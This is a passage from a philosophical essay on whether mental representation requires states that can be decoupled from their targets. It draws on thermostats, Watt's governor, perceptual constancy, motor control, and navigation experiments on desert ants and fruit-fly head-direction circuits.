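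The difference between a detector and a map can seem to be a matter of degree. The thermostat's strip is a detector, but it bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures. This is a very simple structural match. A hundred pressure sensors arranged under a floor in a 10 × 10 grid would provide a richer one. Each sensor only detects a footstep on its own tile, but the grid has the layout of the floor. If we add the sensors one at a time, there doesn't seem to be any point at which the collection of detectors suddenly becomes a map.

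However, a system can have a structure without using it. Suppose that each sensor is wired to its own lamp, which lights up when someone steps on the tile. We could rearrange the sensors' electronics in any order inside a box, and as long as each stayed connected to the right tile and lamp, the lamps would work as before, because the system makes no use of the relations among its internal states. Suppose another device works out how far apart two people are by measuring the distance between two active points in the box. Rearranging the electronics would make its answers wrong, because this device uses the match between the layout of the box and the layout of the floor.

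So using none of the relations differs in kind from using some of them. Systems that use some differ in degree, because a system may use only the order of its states, or also the distances between them, or directions as well. Both sides can then be partly right. The thermostat is a difficult case, because its strip has to bend in step with the temperature, but the furnace responds only to whether the strip has reached one point and makes little or no use of the order of the other positions.

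This scale also differs from context independence. A state can have a great deal of usable structure and still be unable to persist when its connection is broken, as in the example of the toy car's flexible channel.

### Three claims about degrees

It is easy to slide from the claim that independence comes in degrees to the claim that representation does. There are three claims here that we should keep apart:

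1. Independence from context, or from a target, comes in degrees.
2. Being a representation comes in degrees, so that one state can be more of a representation than another.
3. A state is a representation only if its independence reaches a certain threshold.

The navigation example supports claim 1 but not claim 2, because a graded property can be the basis for an all-or-nothing status. Age comes in degrees, but where the voting age is 18, a 60-year-old isn't more entitled to vote than a 20-year-old. A greater range of uses doesn't make something more of its kind either. For example, a master key isn't more of a key than an ordinary one, although it opens more doors.

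Claim 3 needs its own argument, and a threshold could lie in several places. If a representation had to be *completely* independent of context, and Smith is right that nothing is, there would be no representations. Few people would accept this, so anyone who makes context independence a requirement has to require less than complete independence.

At the other extreme, any independence might be enough, just as any bend makes a wire bent even though some wires are more bent than others. The working criterion for decouplability seems to set this kind of standard, since it sets no minimum time for which a state must guide the system without its target. The emulator that anticipates an arm's position for a fraction of a second might then pass, if its target is the arm's present position. Anyone who finds this too easy can demand more, but they then have to explain why a second is enough and a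 tenth of a second isn't.

The best explanation would be that, at some point, a small increase in independence makes a large difference to what the system can do. Water cools gradually, but at 0°C under ordinary pressure it starts to freeze and behaves very differently. Gaining the ability to run a state out of step with its target, which the super-sunflower lacks, might be a similar point, because a system with that ability can compare plans before acting. Whether real nervous systems show such a jump is an empirical question that the philosophical arguments don't settle.

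If there is no jump, the threshold may still exist but be vague. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. A vague boundary would leave some states that we can't classify, which is a weaker result than claim 2. To establish claim 2, one would have to show that a state can fill the role of a representation to a greater or lesser extent. Gładziejewski's view that representations have typical examples but no strict definition makes this possible, since a state might resemble a map in some respects and not in others. But this argument would rest on resemblance to maps and depend little on independence being graded.

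### One scale or several?

Cussins's two measures suggest that independence varies along more than one dimension, although we have mostly treated it as a single scale so far. If we include independence from the target, we can compare states in at least three ways: how long a state can guide the system without contact with its target, in how many contexts it keeps its content and role, and how many uses the system can make of it.

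| State | Time without contact | Range of contexts | Range of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-sunflower tracking the sun | the length of the shade, with growing error | narrow | one, facing the sun |
| Vervet recognising an eagle overhead | none required | various views of the eagle | several, such as hiding or watching |
| Recognising Anna only when she is present | none | wide, from beach to office | many |
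| Remembering in the dark that the shop is to the left | some minutes or more | narrow, fails after an unnoticed turn | several, such as walking there or directing a friend |

The memory of the shop does better than the recognition of Anna on time without contact, but worse on range of contexts. Neither is more independent overall unless we decide how much each scale should count. If one state does at least as well as another on every scale and better on at least one, we can call it more independent without making that decision. In many other cases, there may be no answer to which state is more independent.

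Sometimes the environment determines how much weight each context should get. Suppose one animal finds its way home from 90 per cent of its territory in daylight but only 10 per cent in the dark, while another manages 50 per cent in both. If both travel equally often by day and by night, both average 50 per cent. If 70 per cent of journeys are in daylight, the first animal's average rises to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 per cent, and if only 30 per cent are, it falls to 34 per cent, while the second animal's stays at 50. We can then say which animal is less dependent on context, but only for a given split between day and night travel. There is no equally natural way to weigh an extra hour without contact against an extra use.

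We also have to make a decision about each scale before we can measure it. Time without contact depends on how much error we allow. The slow super-sunflower, which was 1° behind the sun after 40 minutes of shade, would be 5° behind after 200, so we can make the same plant look five times as independent by allowing 5° of error instead of 1°. The range of contexts depends on how finely we divide them, as with the bagel and with the words around a name in a language model. The number of uses depends on whether we count hiding in a bush and hiding in a tree as one response or two. These decisions are manageable if we make them for a particular purpose and apply them to both systems, but simply saying that one creature's representations are more context-independent than another's doesn't settle any of them.

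## Can a state represent while it stays coupled to its target?

However short a time without contact we require, decouplability seems to exclude one of the most familiar examples of representation. When I look at a cup, I seem to be in a state that represents the cup and guides my hand to its handle. But that state lasts only as long as light from the cup is reaching my eyes. If someone turns off the lamp, I may go on thinking about the cup, but I no longer see it. This is the main objection to the criterion:

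1. Seeing a cup involves a state that represents the cup.
2. That state cannot occur and guide me appropriately unless the cup is acting on me.
3. So a state can represent its target without being decouplable from it.

Radical enactivists would deny premise 1, but few people who believe in representations want to give up perceptual ones. A defender of the criterion could instead deny premise 2 by arguing that the same visual state also occurs in memory or imagination. Or the defender could accept the conclusion and apply the criterion only to a narrower class of representations, such as thoughts.

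### Seeing the same size at different distances

Tyler Burge sharply distinguishes perception, which he thinks represents the world, from sensory registration, which he thinks doesn't. A registering state merely reflects how the eyes, ears or skin are being stimulated. On Burge's view, as Ward explains it, *perceptual constancy* turns sensation into perception. This is the capacity to represent something as the same despite significant variation in the stimulation it causes. Animals have constancies for size, shape, distance, motion and colour.

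Size constancy is needed because the image that a cup casts on the retina depends on how far away it is as well as how tall it is:

| Height of cup | Distance from the eye | Angle it takes up at the eye |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 50 cm | 11.4° |
| 10 cm | 1 m | 5.7° |
| 5 cm | 50 cm | 5.7° |

A state that depended only on the angle would change when I stepped back from the tall cup, and would be the same for the tall cup at a metre as for the short cup at half a metre. To get the height right, the visual system also needs information about distance, for example from the slightly different views of the two eyes. The three quantities are related like this:

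**height = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)**

Suppose I misjudge the distance and take the tall cup at a metre to be only 50 centimetres away. It will look 5 centimetres tall. My state, like the sticking fuel gauge, is wrong about a target that is present.

Constancy is also a partial reply to the argument that a representation explains nothing when its target is there to cause the behaviour. The cup's presence may explain why I reach, but not how I open my hand to the same width whether the cup's image is large or small. Ward thinks the gain from attributing representations is this second kind of explanation. We attribute them where a system keeps something constant while its circumstances vary, which is often difficult.

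On Burge's account, a perceptual state is therefore decoupled from any *particular* stimulation, though it may still depend on some stimulation. A creature could have perfect size constancy and still have no visual states in the dark.

Burge doesn't offer constancy as an independent test for representation. Such a test would be circular, because he defines constancies as capacities to *represent* things as the same. He says only that they are necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation in a "rough, non-criterial way". Without the word "represent", the definition might cover too much. A surveyor's instrument that calculates a tower's height from its distance and angle gives the same reading from many places, but we wouldn't say that it perceives the tower. Burge accepts that there are borderline cases, and that anatomy and physiology reveal a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity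 to light to human vision. In his view, the sharp difference appears when we try to explain what the visual systems of mammals and other complex animals achieve.

Orlandi is stricter about absence, requiring that a representation guide performance and be able to occur without what it represents. Visual states can arguably meet this requirement. Someone with a high fever may hallucinate a cup and reach for it, in which case the visual state occurs and guides the person's hand although there is no cup. But the hand closes on nothing, so this isn't the appropriate guidance that the working criterion requires.

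If unsuccessful guidance were enough to make a state a representation, the thermostat's strip would qualify too when a match bends it. Orlandi can exclude the strip with a further formulation, which Ward quotes, requiring a representation to be independent of its causal and statistical antecedents in the stimulus. The strip doesn't meet this requirement because the match bends it by heating it, just as a warm room does. The hallucination is different because it occurs without the light that normally produces a visual state. But it also seems to be a malfunction, and one might wonder why my ability to see a cup correctly should count as a representation because of what happens when I have a fever.

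### Is dependence on the stimulus the mark of perception?

Some philosophers think that needing a stimulus is what makes a state perceptual. Beck argues in *Between Perception and Thought* that perception causally depends on *proximal* stimulation, meaning whatever is reaching the sense organs, such as light on the retina. The stimulation has to maintain the perception, not just start it. This is why people can't see in the dark but can think, remember and visualise there.

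Ned Block objects that some judgements depend on the stimulus just as much as perceptions do. If I see a crowded square and immediately judge that it's crowded, my judgement depends on the light from the square. Beck replies that the light only starts the judgement. I can close my eyes and go on judging that the square is crowded, but I can't go on seeing it.

In *Border Disputes*, Clarke and Beck discuss dependence on the stimulus as one of five ways of marking the border between perception and cognition. The other four appeal to what the states are like for the person who has them, whether they can be revised, whether they belong to a separate module of the mind, and their format. Block prefers format. He thinks perception is always picture-like and cognition typically sentence-like.

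Beck's reply to Block describes a case of cognition that apparently doesn't use sentence-like thoughts. The long-tailed hummingbird often flies more than half a kilometre in search of nectar. If it returns to a flower too soon after emptying it, there will be nothing to drink, but if it waits too long, a competitor may get there first. Suppose a flower refills at 3 microlitres an hour and the bird emptied it 40 minutes ago. Multiplying the rate by the time gives 2 microlitres. In experiments with artificial flowers, hummingbirds timed their visits in a way consistent with this calculation. Beck thinks they do so using approximate magnitudes. He classes the bird's estimate as cognition because the flower is out of range of its senses. The estimate also seems to meet the working criterion.

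If Beck is right about the border between perception and thought, thoughts meet the decouplability criterion and perceptions don't. But Beck doesn't deny that perception represents things. On his view, whether a state can occur without its stimulus tells us what *kind* of representation it is. A state that failed the test would therefore not be a thought, but it might still represent something.

Beck has since changed his account in a way that may help the defender of decouplability. He used to treat perception and cognition as mutually exclusive, but in joint work with Casey O'Callaghan he now holds that they are overlapping collections of capacities. O'Callaghan says in *An adverbialist approach to the perception-cognition distinction* that what matters is the manner in which someone exercises a capacity. I can watch a sofa being carried through a doorway, or I can visualise it to work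 out whether it will fit. If the same capacity is at work in both cases, I exercise it perceptually in the first and cognitively in the second.

Beck supports this with evidence about the sense of approximate number. People use it when they see roughly how many jellybeans are on a counter, but they also seem to use it for approximate arithmetic, when there is no collection to see. In a brain-imaging study he cites, judging whether 4 + 5 is closer to 8 or to 3 was associated with activity in the intraparietal cortex, where he locates this sense, while judging whether 4 + 5 equals 9 or 7 was associated with activity in other areas. Damage to the parietal lobe can also impair approximate arithmetic while sparing exact arithmetic.

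Concepts are a similar example. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes how someone can apply the concept of sport to people running around in a field, then use the same concept to decide what to play that week. The second, offline use is central to his account of thinking. He notes that psychologists have mostly studied the first use because people in experiments respond to stimuli.

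### Does a steam-engine governor represent speed?

Perception is a hard case partly because we don't know exactly what its states are. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used a much simpler coupled system, James Watt's steam engine governor, to argue that cognition might work without representations.

The governor keeps an engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel drives a vertical spindle, which has two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so that the engine slows down. When the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens. If the speed stays constant for a while, the arms settle at an angle given by:

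**cos(angle) = g ÷ (arm length × spindle speed²)**

The angle is measured from the vertical, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), and the spindle speed is in radians per second. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, 53° at 70 and 62° at 80. The angle could be taken to represent the speed.

Van Gelder gave four reasons for resisting this temptation, and Bechtel replies to each in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Van Gelder's first reason was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they describe one without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form the linkage could use.

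Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but thinks the angle does represent the speed because the valve uses the angle as an indicator of the speed.

Van Gelder then denied that the arms' angle even correlates properly with the engine's speed, since the arms lag whenever the speed changes. Suppose the spindle accelerates from 60 to 70 turns a minute and the arms have so far risen only to 45°, the angle at which they would settle at about 65. Bechtel regards such a lag as a partial misrepresentation, which any theory of representation should allow. If he is right, the governor misrepresents the speed by about 5 turns a minute while the flywheel is driving it.

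Van Gelder thought his fourth reason was the deepest. The arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other, and he considered this relationship too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing can't stand in for something that it's coupled to and helps to change, and he seems right. A cyclist who watches a speedometer and pedals to stay at 20 kilometres an hour constantly changes the speed, but the speedometer still shows it.

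Bechtel's positive account is more doubtful, because it applies so widely. The float in a toilet cistern rises with the water and closes a valve when the water is high enough. It puts information about the water level into a form the valve can use, and a designer put it there for that purpose. So on his account the float seems to represent the water level. Bechtel might accept this, since he calls the governor's representation very low-level and not particularly interesting. But the result is close to what Ramsey called pan-representationalism.

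Anthony Chemero takes a position between the two. He has defended the view that we can describe systems like the governor as representational, but he asks what the description adds once we have equations for how the system behaves. One answer is that it shows what different designs have in common. If an engineer replaced the arms with an electronic sensor, the old equation for the angle would no longer apply, but the valve would still need something that varied with the speed. But the engineer could make the same point by talking about signals, without saying they have content.

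The working criterion excludes the governor because, if the spindle comes loose from the flywheel, the arms drop, the valve opens wide and the engine races. Bechtel's supporters will regard this exclusion as a mistake, but anyone who finds it absurd that a cistern float could represent will welcome it. The governor is therefore a weak counterexample to the criterion. Seeing a cup is a stronger one, because most people accept that perception represents things before they have heard any theory of representation.

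### States that direct action

The governor's arms respond to the engine's speed and also move the valve, so we might ask whether their angle means "the engine is running fast", "close the valve" or both. Millikan (1995) clarifies the difference with a shopping list. If I use the list to decide what to buy, it is *directive*, because it specifies what is to be done, and if I end up with the wrong things in my bag, the mistake is in what I bought. If I use it as an inventory of the bag, it is *descriptive*, because it states what is the case, and any mismatch is a mistake in the list.

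Millikan proposed that some representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. A parent who shouts "Car!" tells a child that a car is coming and also to get off the road. A frog's brain might contain something similar, a state that a small moving object triggers and that makes the frog snap at it. If this state represents anything, it may do so while coupled to both the stimulus and the response. It would then be a counterexample to the working criterion and to criteria like Sterelny's, which require that a state not be tied to one response.

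But calling the frog's state a pushmi-pullyu representation doesn't show that it is a representation. The label also may not distinguish the frog's state from a person's belief that Paris is in France. Teleosemantics is a family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain content by biological function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if the core claims of teleosemantics are true and simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then all representations are.

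Mark Rowlands and Shaun Gallagher disagree about whether the small adjustments people make during an action are representational. Rowlands's examples include a fielder's fingers moving into position to catch a fast ball. He also cites Alfred Yarbus's recordings of people's eye movements as they looked at a painting of a visitor arriving in a room. The viewers' eyes followed different paths for different tasks, such as judging the ages of the people in the painting or remembering their clothes, though the viewers weren't consciously controlling these movements.

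Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, denies that such adjustments represent anything, because they can't be decoupled from the action. The fielder's finger movements depend from moment to moment on the sight of the ball and on feedback from the hand. Without them, whatever remains is no longer part of a catch. Gallagher points out that even Clark and Grush, who defend emulators as representations, concede that the emulators involved in basic motor control are not fully decouplable from current input.

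Rowlands replies that error is all the decoupling we can reasonably demand. If the fielder's fingers point up when they should point down, the fielder has failed to track the ball and is decoupled from it in the relevant sense. Gallagher answers that someone sitting in an armchair and imagining a catch has decoupled the catch from any ball without misrepresenting anything, so decoupling can't just be a kind of error. He is right that the two are different. But when he concludes that the fielder's adjustments aren't representational, he assumes that representations must be decouplable, which a critic of the criterion disputes.

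Ward's account of purely directive states requires decoupling from behaviour instead of from a target. In her view, such a state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. A contribution is *specific* if small changes to the state make correspondingly small changes to the outcome. This condition excludes, for example, the cerebellar states that keep people balanced. They help someone throw a ball, but they also help with almost everything else, so they don't represent throwing.

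Ward contrasts two states involved in moving the hand. A state of the premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements, can make a monkey grasp an object. The movements vary with the object's shape and slipperiness and the hand's starting position, but the result is a grasp each time. According to Ward, saying that the state represents grasping helps to explain how the monkey succeeds in such varied conditions. A motor neuron in the spinal cord, by contrast, can make a muscle contract in only one way, by releasing a chemical where the nerve meets the muscle. Ward calls it a *trigger* and thinks we can explain its effect in ordinary causal terms, without saying that it represents the command "contract".

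Ward's test requires a *single* state that can lead to different behaviours. The governor fails it, because any given arm angle affects the valve in only one way. The governor keeps the engine's speed constant by opening the valve on some occasions and closing it on others, but it does this by going into different states. A thermostat connected to both a furnace and an air conditioner seems to pass. If its dial is set to 20°C, that setting leads to heating in winter and cooling in summer, and a slightly higher setting makes the room slightly warmer. It is fairly natural to say that the setting represents the temperature the room is supposed to have, but someone might reply that this is only because people read the dial.

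One objection, part of which Ward credits to Ramsey, is that almost any state passes if we divide behaviour finely enough. A motor neuron meets its muscle at many points, and a contraction requires only enough of them to release the chemical. We could call each sufficient combination of points a different way of producing the contraction. We could also say that a heart beating 80 times a minute is doing something different from one beating 90 times a minute. The motor neuron and the heart would then have directive representations after all.

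Ward offers two replies. The first is that the purpose of an explanation determines which differences count, and scientists explaining a movement rarely care which junctions released the chemical. But then a state is a representation only relative to some purpose, and there may be one for which the motor neuron qualifies. Her second reply is that two behaviours are different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different. This makes the answer depend less on our interests, but Ward acknowledges that the reply may be circular, or may just replace the question of how to count behaviours with the question of how to count that system's functions. She doesn't claim to have solved the problem, which also arose over how to count stimuli.

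Ward's account doesn't require the absence of anything the state responds to. Even if the monkey's premotor state occurred only when an object was in view, the account would count it as a representation as long as the monkey could grasp in different ways. If Ward is right, a state can represent an outcome while remaining tightly coupled to a stimulus.

### Detectors inside a cognitive system

Rupert defends states that seem even less independent than the monkey's. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, argues that a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions:

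1. It helps to explain what a cognitive system does, where this means a system whose parts interact to produce intelligent behaviour.
2. It contributes partly by tracking the very things that the behaviour is directed at.
3. Its role depends on distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning by backpropagation, in which a network changes the strength of its connections according to how much each contributed to an error.

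Some cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process most visual information, fire in response to edges at a particular angle. Ramsey would say that such a cell is only a relay in a causal chain. Rupert replies that the cell's activity is one step in a long process that lets someone see a table, who may then put a coffee cup on it or push it against the door to keep out an intruder. The cell has no fixed connection to either action, but it contributes to both by tracking an edge.

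Rupert also thinks Ramsey's argument against detectors proves too much. Ramsey argues that the relations that make something a detector occur throughout nature, including in thermostats and immune systems, so they can't give a state a distinctively representational role. Rupert answers that a common ingredient can contribute to a distinctive role, depending on the larger system it is part of. Electrostatic forces, for example, also occur throughout nature, but they help nucleic acids play a distinctive role in copying genetic information.

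This is a good reply to the claim that no detector could ever be a representation, but it doesn't show that being part of a cognitive system is enough to make a detector one. A blood vessel in V1 also helps someone see a table. Condition 2 excludes it because it doesn't track the table, but that condition requires little more than being a useful detector. Rupert deliberately avoids saying whether detectors outside minds represent anything, or whether mental representations form part of a wider class. He says what makes a detector *mental*, then argues that such a detector has enough in common with ordinary representations to be called one. Ramsey could reply that this illustrates his complaint that "representation" has come to mean little more than an inner state with effects.

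Rupert's examples make it harder to deny that a state represents just because it is coupled to its target. The edge cell may depend on current light, but it is far from a simple trigger like that of a knee-jerk reflex. To exclude it, a defender of decouplability has to explain why dependence on a stimulus matters more than the variety of ways the system can use the result.

### What the defences cost

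The criterion requires only that a state *can* be decoupled, so a defender can argue that the state I am in when I see the cup passes because it can also occur when I remember or imagine the cup. Beck and O'Callaghan's overlapping capacities and Rupert's remark that people also use some of the visual system's detectors when they imagine things make this more plausible.

But a shared capacity doesn't guarantee a shared state. Reading and writing both draw on someone's knowledge of spelling, but we wouldn't conclude that a reader is in the same state as a writer. The defence needs evidence that the same state that guides my hand to a visible cup can guide me when the cup is out of sight.

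The defence also has an odd consequence. Suppose two people's vision works in exactly the same way, except that one of them can't reuse any visual state in memory, imagination or dreams. They judge the cup's size equally well and pick it up equally easily, but the defence implies that only the person who can reuse visual states has one that represents the cup. Yet the difference seems to concern what else they can do with their visual states, not whether they see the cup as being a certain way. People with aphantasia may be somewhat like the person who can't reuse visual states, since they report having no visual imagery, although many of them do have visual dreams.

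We also need to decide what counts as an ability. Ward reasonably includes what a brain state would do if the person lost a finger and had to grasp differently. But we can't count everything a state could do after *any* change to the system. An engineer could attach a heater and a timer to the thermostat's strip so that it bent on schedule without any change in the room's temperature, but the strip doesn't have that ability now. The defender should therefore count only what the system can do as currently organised, which may be hard to specify for a brain that is always learning.

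The alternative is to stop rejecting premise 2 and apply the criterion only to thought. This fits the examples that made the criterion attractive, such as wondering about the oven from the office, and it lets us accept Burge's view of perception and Ward's view of action. The main drawback is that we could no longer use decouplability to explain what makes a state a representation, and would need a different explanation of what seeing a cup and thinking about it have in common. Ward suggests that both involve keeping something constant despite variation, but if that is what matters, the target's absence is just one of the variations a system may have to handle.

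The restricted criterion also risks being trivial. If we define thought as whatever can go on without a stimulus, the criterion is true of thoughts by definition. To avoid this, we have to identify thoughts in some other way, for example by their sentence-like format. But suppose a creature forms the sentence-like judgement "the cup is full" whenever it sees a full cup, infers that it should carry the cup carefully, and loses the judgement as soon as it looks away. The judgement could be false, and the creature reasons with it while it lasts. It is hard to see why the judgement should fail to represent the cup merely because the creature can't keep it in mind.

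## How far are the internal states of navigating animals decoupled?

Navigating animals have to find places they can't currently perceive. Experimenters can move the animal, hide the place or turn off the lights, then measure how well the animal still finds its way. This makes navigation probably the best biological test of decouplability. Desert ants, fruit flies and rats are especially well studied, and their internal states are decoupled from the world in different ways.

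### The ant's way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* look for food on North African salt pans, which often have no landmarks. An ant may wander more than 100 metres before it finds something, but then walks straight back to its nest. It does this by path integration, combining the distance and direction of each stretch of the journey into a running estimate of the way home, called the home vector. For example, an ant that has walked 6 metres east and then 8 metres north is 10 metres from its nest and should head roughly south-west. The ant judges direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

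Ziegler and Wehner (1997), in *Time-courses of memory decay in vector-based and landmark-based systems of navigation*, trained ants to visit a feeder, caught them once they had picked up food, and released them several hundred metres away. The ants ran straight to where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them and started searching there, so the smell or sight of the real nest wasn't guiding them. Ants released without a home vector showed no clear preference for that direction.

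Ziegler and Wehner kept other ants captive for up to ten days before releasing them. They scored the ants' directions on a scale where 1 means that every ant headed exactly home and 0 means no tendency to head home. The score was 0.97 for ants released immediately, 0.65 after one day, 0.50 after four and 0.25 after six, by which time the ants were no longer reliably heading home. They tested distance with a long channel and a feeder 12 metres from the nest. The median error was 1.1 metres at first, 3.6 after four days and 8.2 after six. In their fitted curves, accuracy falls to about 37 per cent of its original level in 4.5 days for direction and 2.5 days for distance.

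These times may overstate how long the running estimate lasts. The ants had often made the same trip more than 20 times, so they may also have had a more durable memory of that particular route. But Pisokas, Rössler and colleagues report in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory* that although the home vector resets as soon as an ant enters its nest, ants that can't get back to the nest can still use it several hours later.

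The home vector therefore meets the working criterion easily, but it depends heavily on context. Like my thought in the dark street that the shop is to my left, it leads the ant to the wrong place if someone moves the ant without its noticing. The ant also needs light from the sky to turn a stored direction into a direction to walk in, although the light carries no information about where the nest is.

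### Distances or steps?

To find out how ants measure distance, researchers in Tunisia changed the length of the ants' legs. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder, caught them there, and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut the legs down to stumps. They then put each ant in a longer channel and recorded where it stopped walking straight and began to search for the nest. Each group had 25 ants.

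If an ant measures distance by something like counting strides, it should take as many strides home as it took on the way out. The researchers measured stride lengths in other ants. At 13.0 millimetres a stride, 10 metres is about 769 strides, which gives these rough predictions:

| Legs on the way home | Average stride (mm) | Length of 769 strides (m) | Median distance before searching (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
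| Normal | 13.0 | 10.0 | 10.20 |
| Stilts | 14.8 | 11.4 | 15.30 |
| Stumps | 8.6 | 6.6 | 5.75 |

The errors go in the right direction, but the ants on stilts overshot by much more than we'd expect from their strides. The researchers closed most of this gap by assuming that these ants walked at 0.48 metres a second, although they averaged 0.29. A later analysis by the same group, which corrected for speed differently, reported good agreement. The best evidence for the stride hypothesis is probably the second test, in which the researchers returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their new legs. The ants on stilts then searched at 10.55 metres and the ants on stumps at 10.25, as we'd expect if they had measured both journeys with the same legs.

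We could say that the ants on stilts misrepresented the distance to the nest, or that they took the right number of strides and didn't represent the nest's location at all. Tyler Burge reads path integration in the second way, although he is willing to find representation in perception. Lande (2017), in *O Ant, Where Art Thou?*, explains Burge's view by describing what the ant does in terms of its body. The ant keeps track of things like the stress on its joints and the pattern of light on its eyes, turns until the light is right, and walks until its joints have been stressed enough. Lande compares this to how he got out of a large shop when he was lost as a child, by walking to a wall and following it round without any idea where the entrance was. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, on the other hand, takes path integration to be a sign of real spatial representation.

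If Burge is right, the home vector is like the stairwell timer, which met the criterion without clearly representing anything. But I think his description leaves out the important point that how much stress is "enough" isn't simply the amount that built up on the way out. An ant that wandered for 30 metres and an ant that walked 10 metres in a straight line may end up in the same spot, and both will then walk about 10 metres home. So the ant's state depends much more on where it is relative to the nest than on the sensations it had while getting there. This looks rather like the constancy that Burge treats as the mark of perception. Burge could reply that what stays constant is still only an instruction to take so many steps at such an angle to the light.

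We could test this reply by checking whether ants can transfer a distance from one measure to another. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes two separate odometers, one based on strides and one based on optic flow, the movement of the ground's image across the eye. Suppose an ant could measure the outward journey only by strides and the journey home only by optic flow. If it still searched in the right place, a mere instruction to take a number of strides couldn't explain its success, and it would be natural to say that it had stored a distance. If it failed, Burge's reading would be more plausible. The paper's view that each odometer has its own memory gives Burge some support, but not much unless it also turns out that ants can't use either memory in place of the other.

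A second test is whether an animal can put its internal states to new uses. We'd have more reason to attribute a representation of the nest's location to an ant if it could combine its home vector with a remembered route to work out a path between two places it had only ever reached from the nest. *Behavioral ecology of odometric memories in desert ants* (2006) reports a much simpler test, in which ants trained five times at one distance, 6 or 12 metres, and then faced the other. It found no sign that the ants integrated several memories of distance. This is only weak evidence against representation, because an ant that represented both distances might have no reason to blend them.

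### The fly's compass in the dark

In fruit flies, we can observe the internal state as well as the behaviour. A ring of neurons in the middle of the fly's brain acts as a compass. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman fixed flies' heads in place, let the flies walk on a floating ball, and imaged these neurons' activity. They divided the ring into 16 wedges of 22.5° each. There was usually one patch of activity, called the bump, which moved round the ring as the fly turned. When the fly could see a bright stripe that moved as it turned, the bump followed the stripe.

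In complete darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, with errors that built up over time. So the bump doesn't depend on sight, but the fly's movements still acted on it. According to *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, the heading estimate in darkness relies entirely on signals of the fly's own motion. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how a second group of neurons carries these signals and moves the bump round the ring.

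Flies standing still in the dark provide a stricter test, because neither landmarks nor turns can move the bump. Seelig and Jayaraman analysed 499 such stops by 11 flies, lasting 6.7 seconds on average. When a fly started walking again, the bump was on average 1° from where it had been, with a standard deviation of about 44°. The memory sometimes lasted more than 30 seconds, even when the activity became so faint that the bump had almost disappeared.

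*Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) recovers 445 of these stops from the published graphs and sorts them by duration. The bump was within one wedge of its old position after 64 per cent of stops lasting up to 3.2 seconds and 42 per cent of stops lasting 11 to 36 seconds. The standard deviation was already about 41° after the shortest stops and rose to about 52° after the longest, so most of the spread probably isn't due to forgetting. The paper reaches the same conclusion from a comparison involving flies that stood still with a stripe in view.

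We can separate the two parts with a formula that Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, fit to recordings of the same circuit:

**mean squared difference = 2 × D × time + a fixed amount**

*D* measures how fast the bump wanders at random, and the fixed amount covers errors that don't grow over time, such as measurement noise. If we take 3 and 15 seconds as typical of the shortest and longest stops, the squared difference grows from 41² to 52², or about 85 square degrees a second. The wandering alone would then come to about 29° after 10 seconds and 58° after 40. These figures are rough, because the stops of intermediate length don't fall neatly on the line.

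Drift is evidence that the connection really is broken, since we'd suspect an undetected cue if the bump stayed perfectly accurate in the dark for hours. It also lets us measure how long the state remains useful without the connection. If the drift is random, doubling the error we allow quadruples that time, but for the slow super-sunflower, whose error grew steadily, it only doubles the time. So which of two systems stays useful longer can depend on how much error we allow as well as on how fast each one drifts.

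In recordings from 15 flies, Yad and Nabila found that the bump and the fly's heading drifted apart fastest in darkness. But they couldn't establish that darkness added drift during short periods when the fly wasn't turning, so much of the error may come from measuring turns badly rather than from forgetting. We'd expect some drift from a circuit of this kind. In computer models that they trained on the fly's wiring, the error in holding a heading was usually below 1°, but rose to between 10° and 28° when they changed the strength of every connection by 1 per cent.

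The standing fly's compass may not be decoupled from the fly's heading. If the fly turned, motion signals would move the bump, so we could say that the connection is still there and there is just no turn to register. Keeping the bump accurate is also easy while the fly stands still, because its heading doesn't change. The compass is clearly decoupled from the landmarks that normally fix the bump's position. Whether it is also decoupled from its target depends on whether the target is the fly's direction relative to those landmarks or just how far the fly has turned.

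Moving the bump changes what the fly does, so the bump isn't merely a side effect of turning. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, the experimenters made the bump jump by stimulating neurons while the fly was keeping to a course. The fly typically turned in the direction that brought the bump back, and in 40 per cent of trials the bump returned to where it had started. The compass also has more than one use. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, published in 2026, links it to how flies that lose an odour plume find their way back to its edge.

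### A direction kept overnight

Flies can also remember their heading for much longer than half a minute. *Drosophila require both green and UV wavelengths for sun orientation* reports that flies resumed roughly the same flight direction after resting in the dark for one or two hours. After eight hours, there was no relation between the old direction and the new one.

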